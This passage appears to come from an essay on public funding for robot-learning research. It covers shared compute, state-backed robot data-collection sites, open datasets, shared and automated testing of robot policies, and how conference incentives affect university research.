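Governments have spent most visibly on computing. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began piloting the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics time on government and company machines. In 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with 5,448 NVIDIA chips, at the University of Bristol. Even if those chips were no faster than A100s, the whole machine could repeat OpenVLA's final training run in about four hours. Training the 7-billion-parameter Cosmos video model would take nine or ten days, which is more time on the whole machine than any one group could expect to get.

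Shared clusters like these would let universities run the experiments that OpenVLA's developers had to skip, such as varying the size of the backbone. The clusters also become more important as developers turn to video models. But a cluster can only train more versions of a policy, and someone still has to test each one on a robot.

China has also paid for robots and operators. A Shanghai centre backed by national and local government opened a training ground with more than 100 humanoids in January 2025, and more than 70 such sites were operating across the country by mid-2026. If each recorded 11 hours of data a day, as AgiBot's factory did in its first months, 70 sites would produce about 190,000 hours in 250 working days. That is roughly 15 times the total in the main public robot datasets, but well below the 500,000 hours Generalist could record in a year at its 2025 pace.

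Whether universities benefit depends on who receives the recordings. A state-backed centre in Beijing worked with Peking University and others to publish RoboMIND, a dataset of about 107,000 recordings covering 479 tasks on four kinds of robot. It also includes 5,000 failed attempts, which most laboratories throw away. The buyers of Leju's humanoids are largely municipal companies, which have no obvious reason to share the data. Japan's government-funded association AIRoA has been more open, releasing 5,025 hours of recordings from 44 robots. Purpose-built halls also lack the variety of scenes that made DROID useful.

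Shared test sites come closest to addressing the shortage of people. The Singapore-funded RoboColosseum has promised 10,000 free hours. At three minutes an attempt, that would cover about 200,000 attempts, enough to test nearly 700 policies 290 times each. RoboArena instead divides the testing among several universities. Reuss also recommends ManipulationNet, which gives laboratories standard sets of objects so that they can run the same tests on their own robots.

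Automation could let such sites run more tests. In 2025 a Berkeley group described AutoEval, in which one network judges from a camera image whether an attempt succeeded and another policy puts the objects back. It cut the human time needed for testing by more than 99%. The group also let outsiders submit policies to run on its robots. So far this works only for simple tasks that a robot can undo, such as opening a drawer or moving an object. It would not work for cooking an egg, or for folding a shirt unless the robot could also crumple it again randomly enough.

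Researchers use shared sites to test finished policies, whereas a company's testers work beside its engineers and can tell them the same day why a gripper keeps slipping. Universities would need permanent technicians and operators to do this, but ordinary research grants mostly pay for students, who leave after a few years. Reviewers would also have to value the results. Students would have a reason to seek independent real-robot tests if conferences gave a modest score on one more weight than 99% on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. That change would cost almost nothing.
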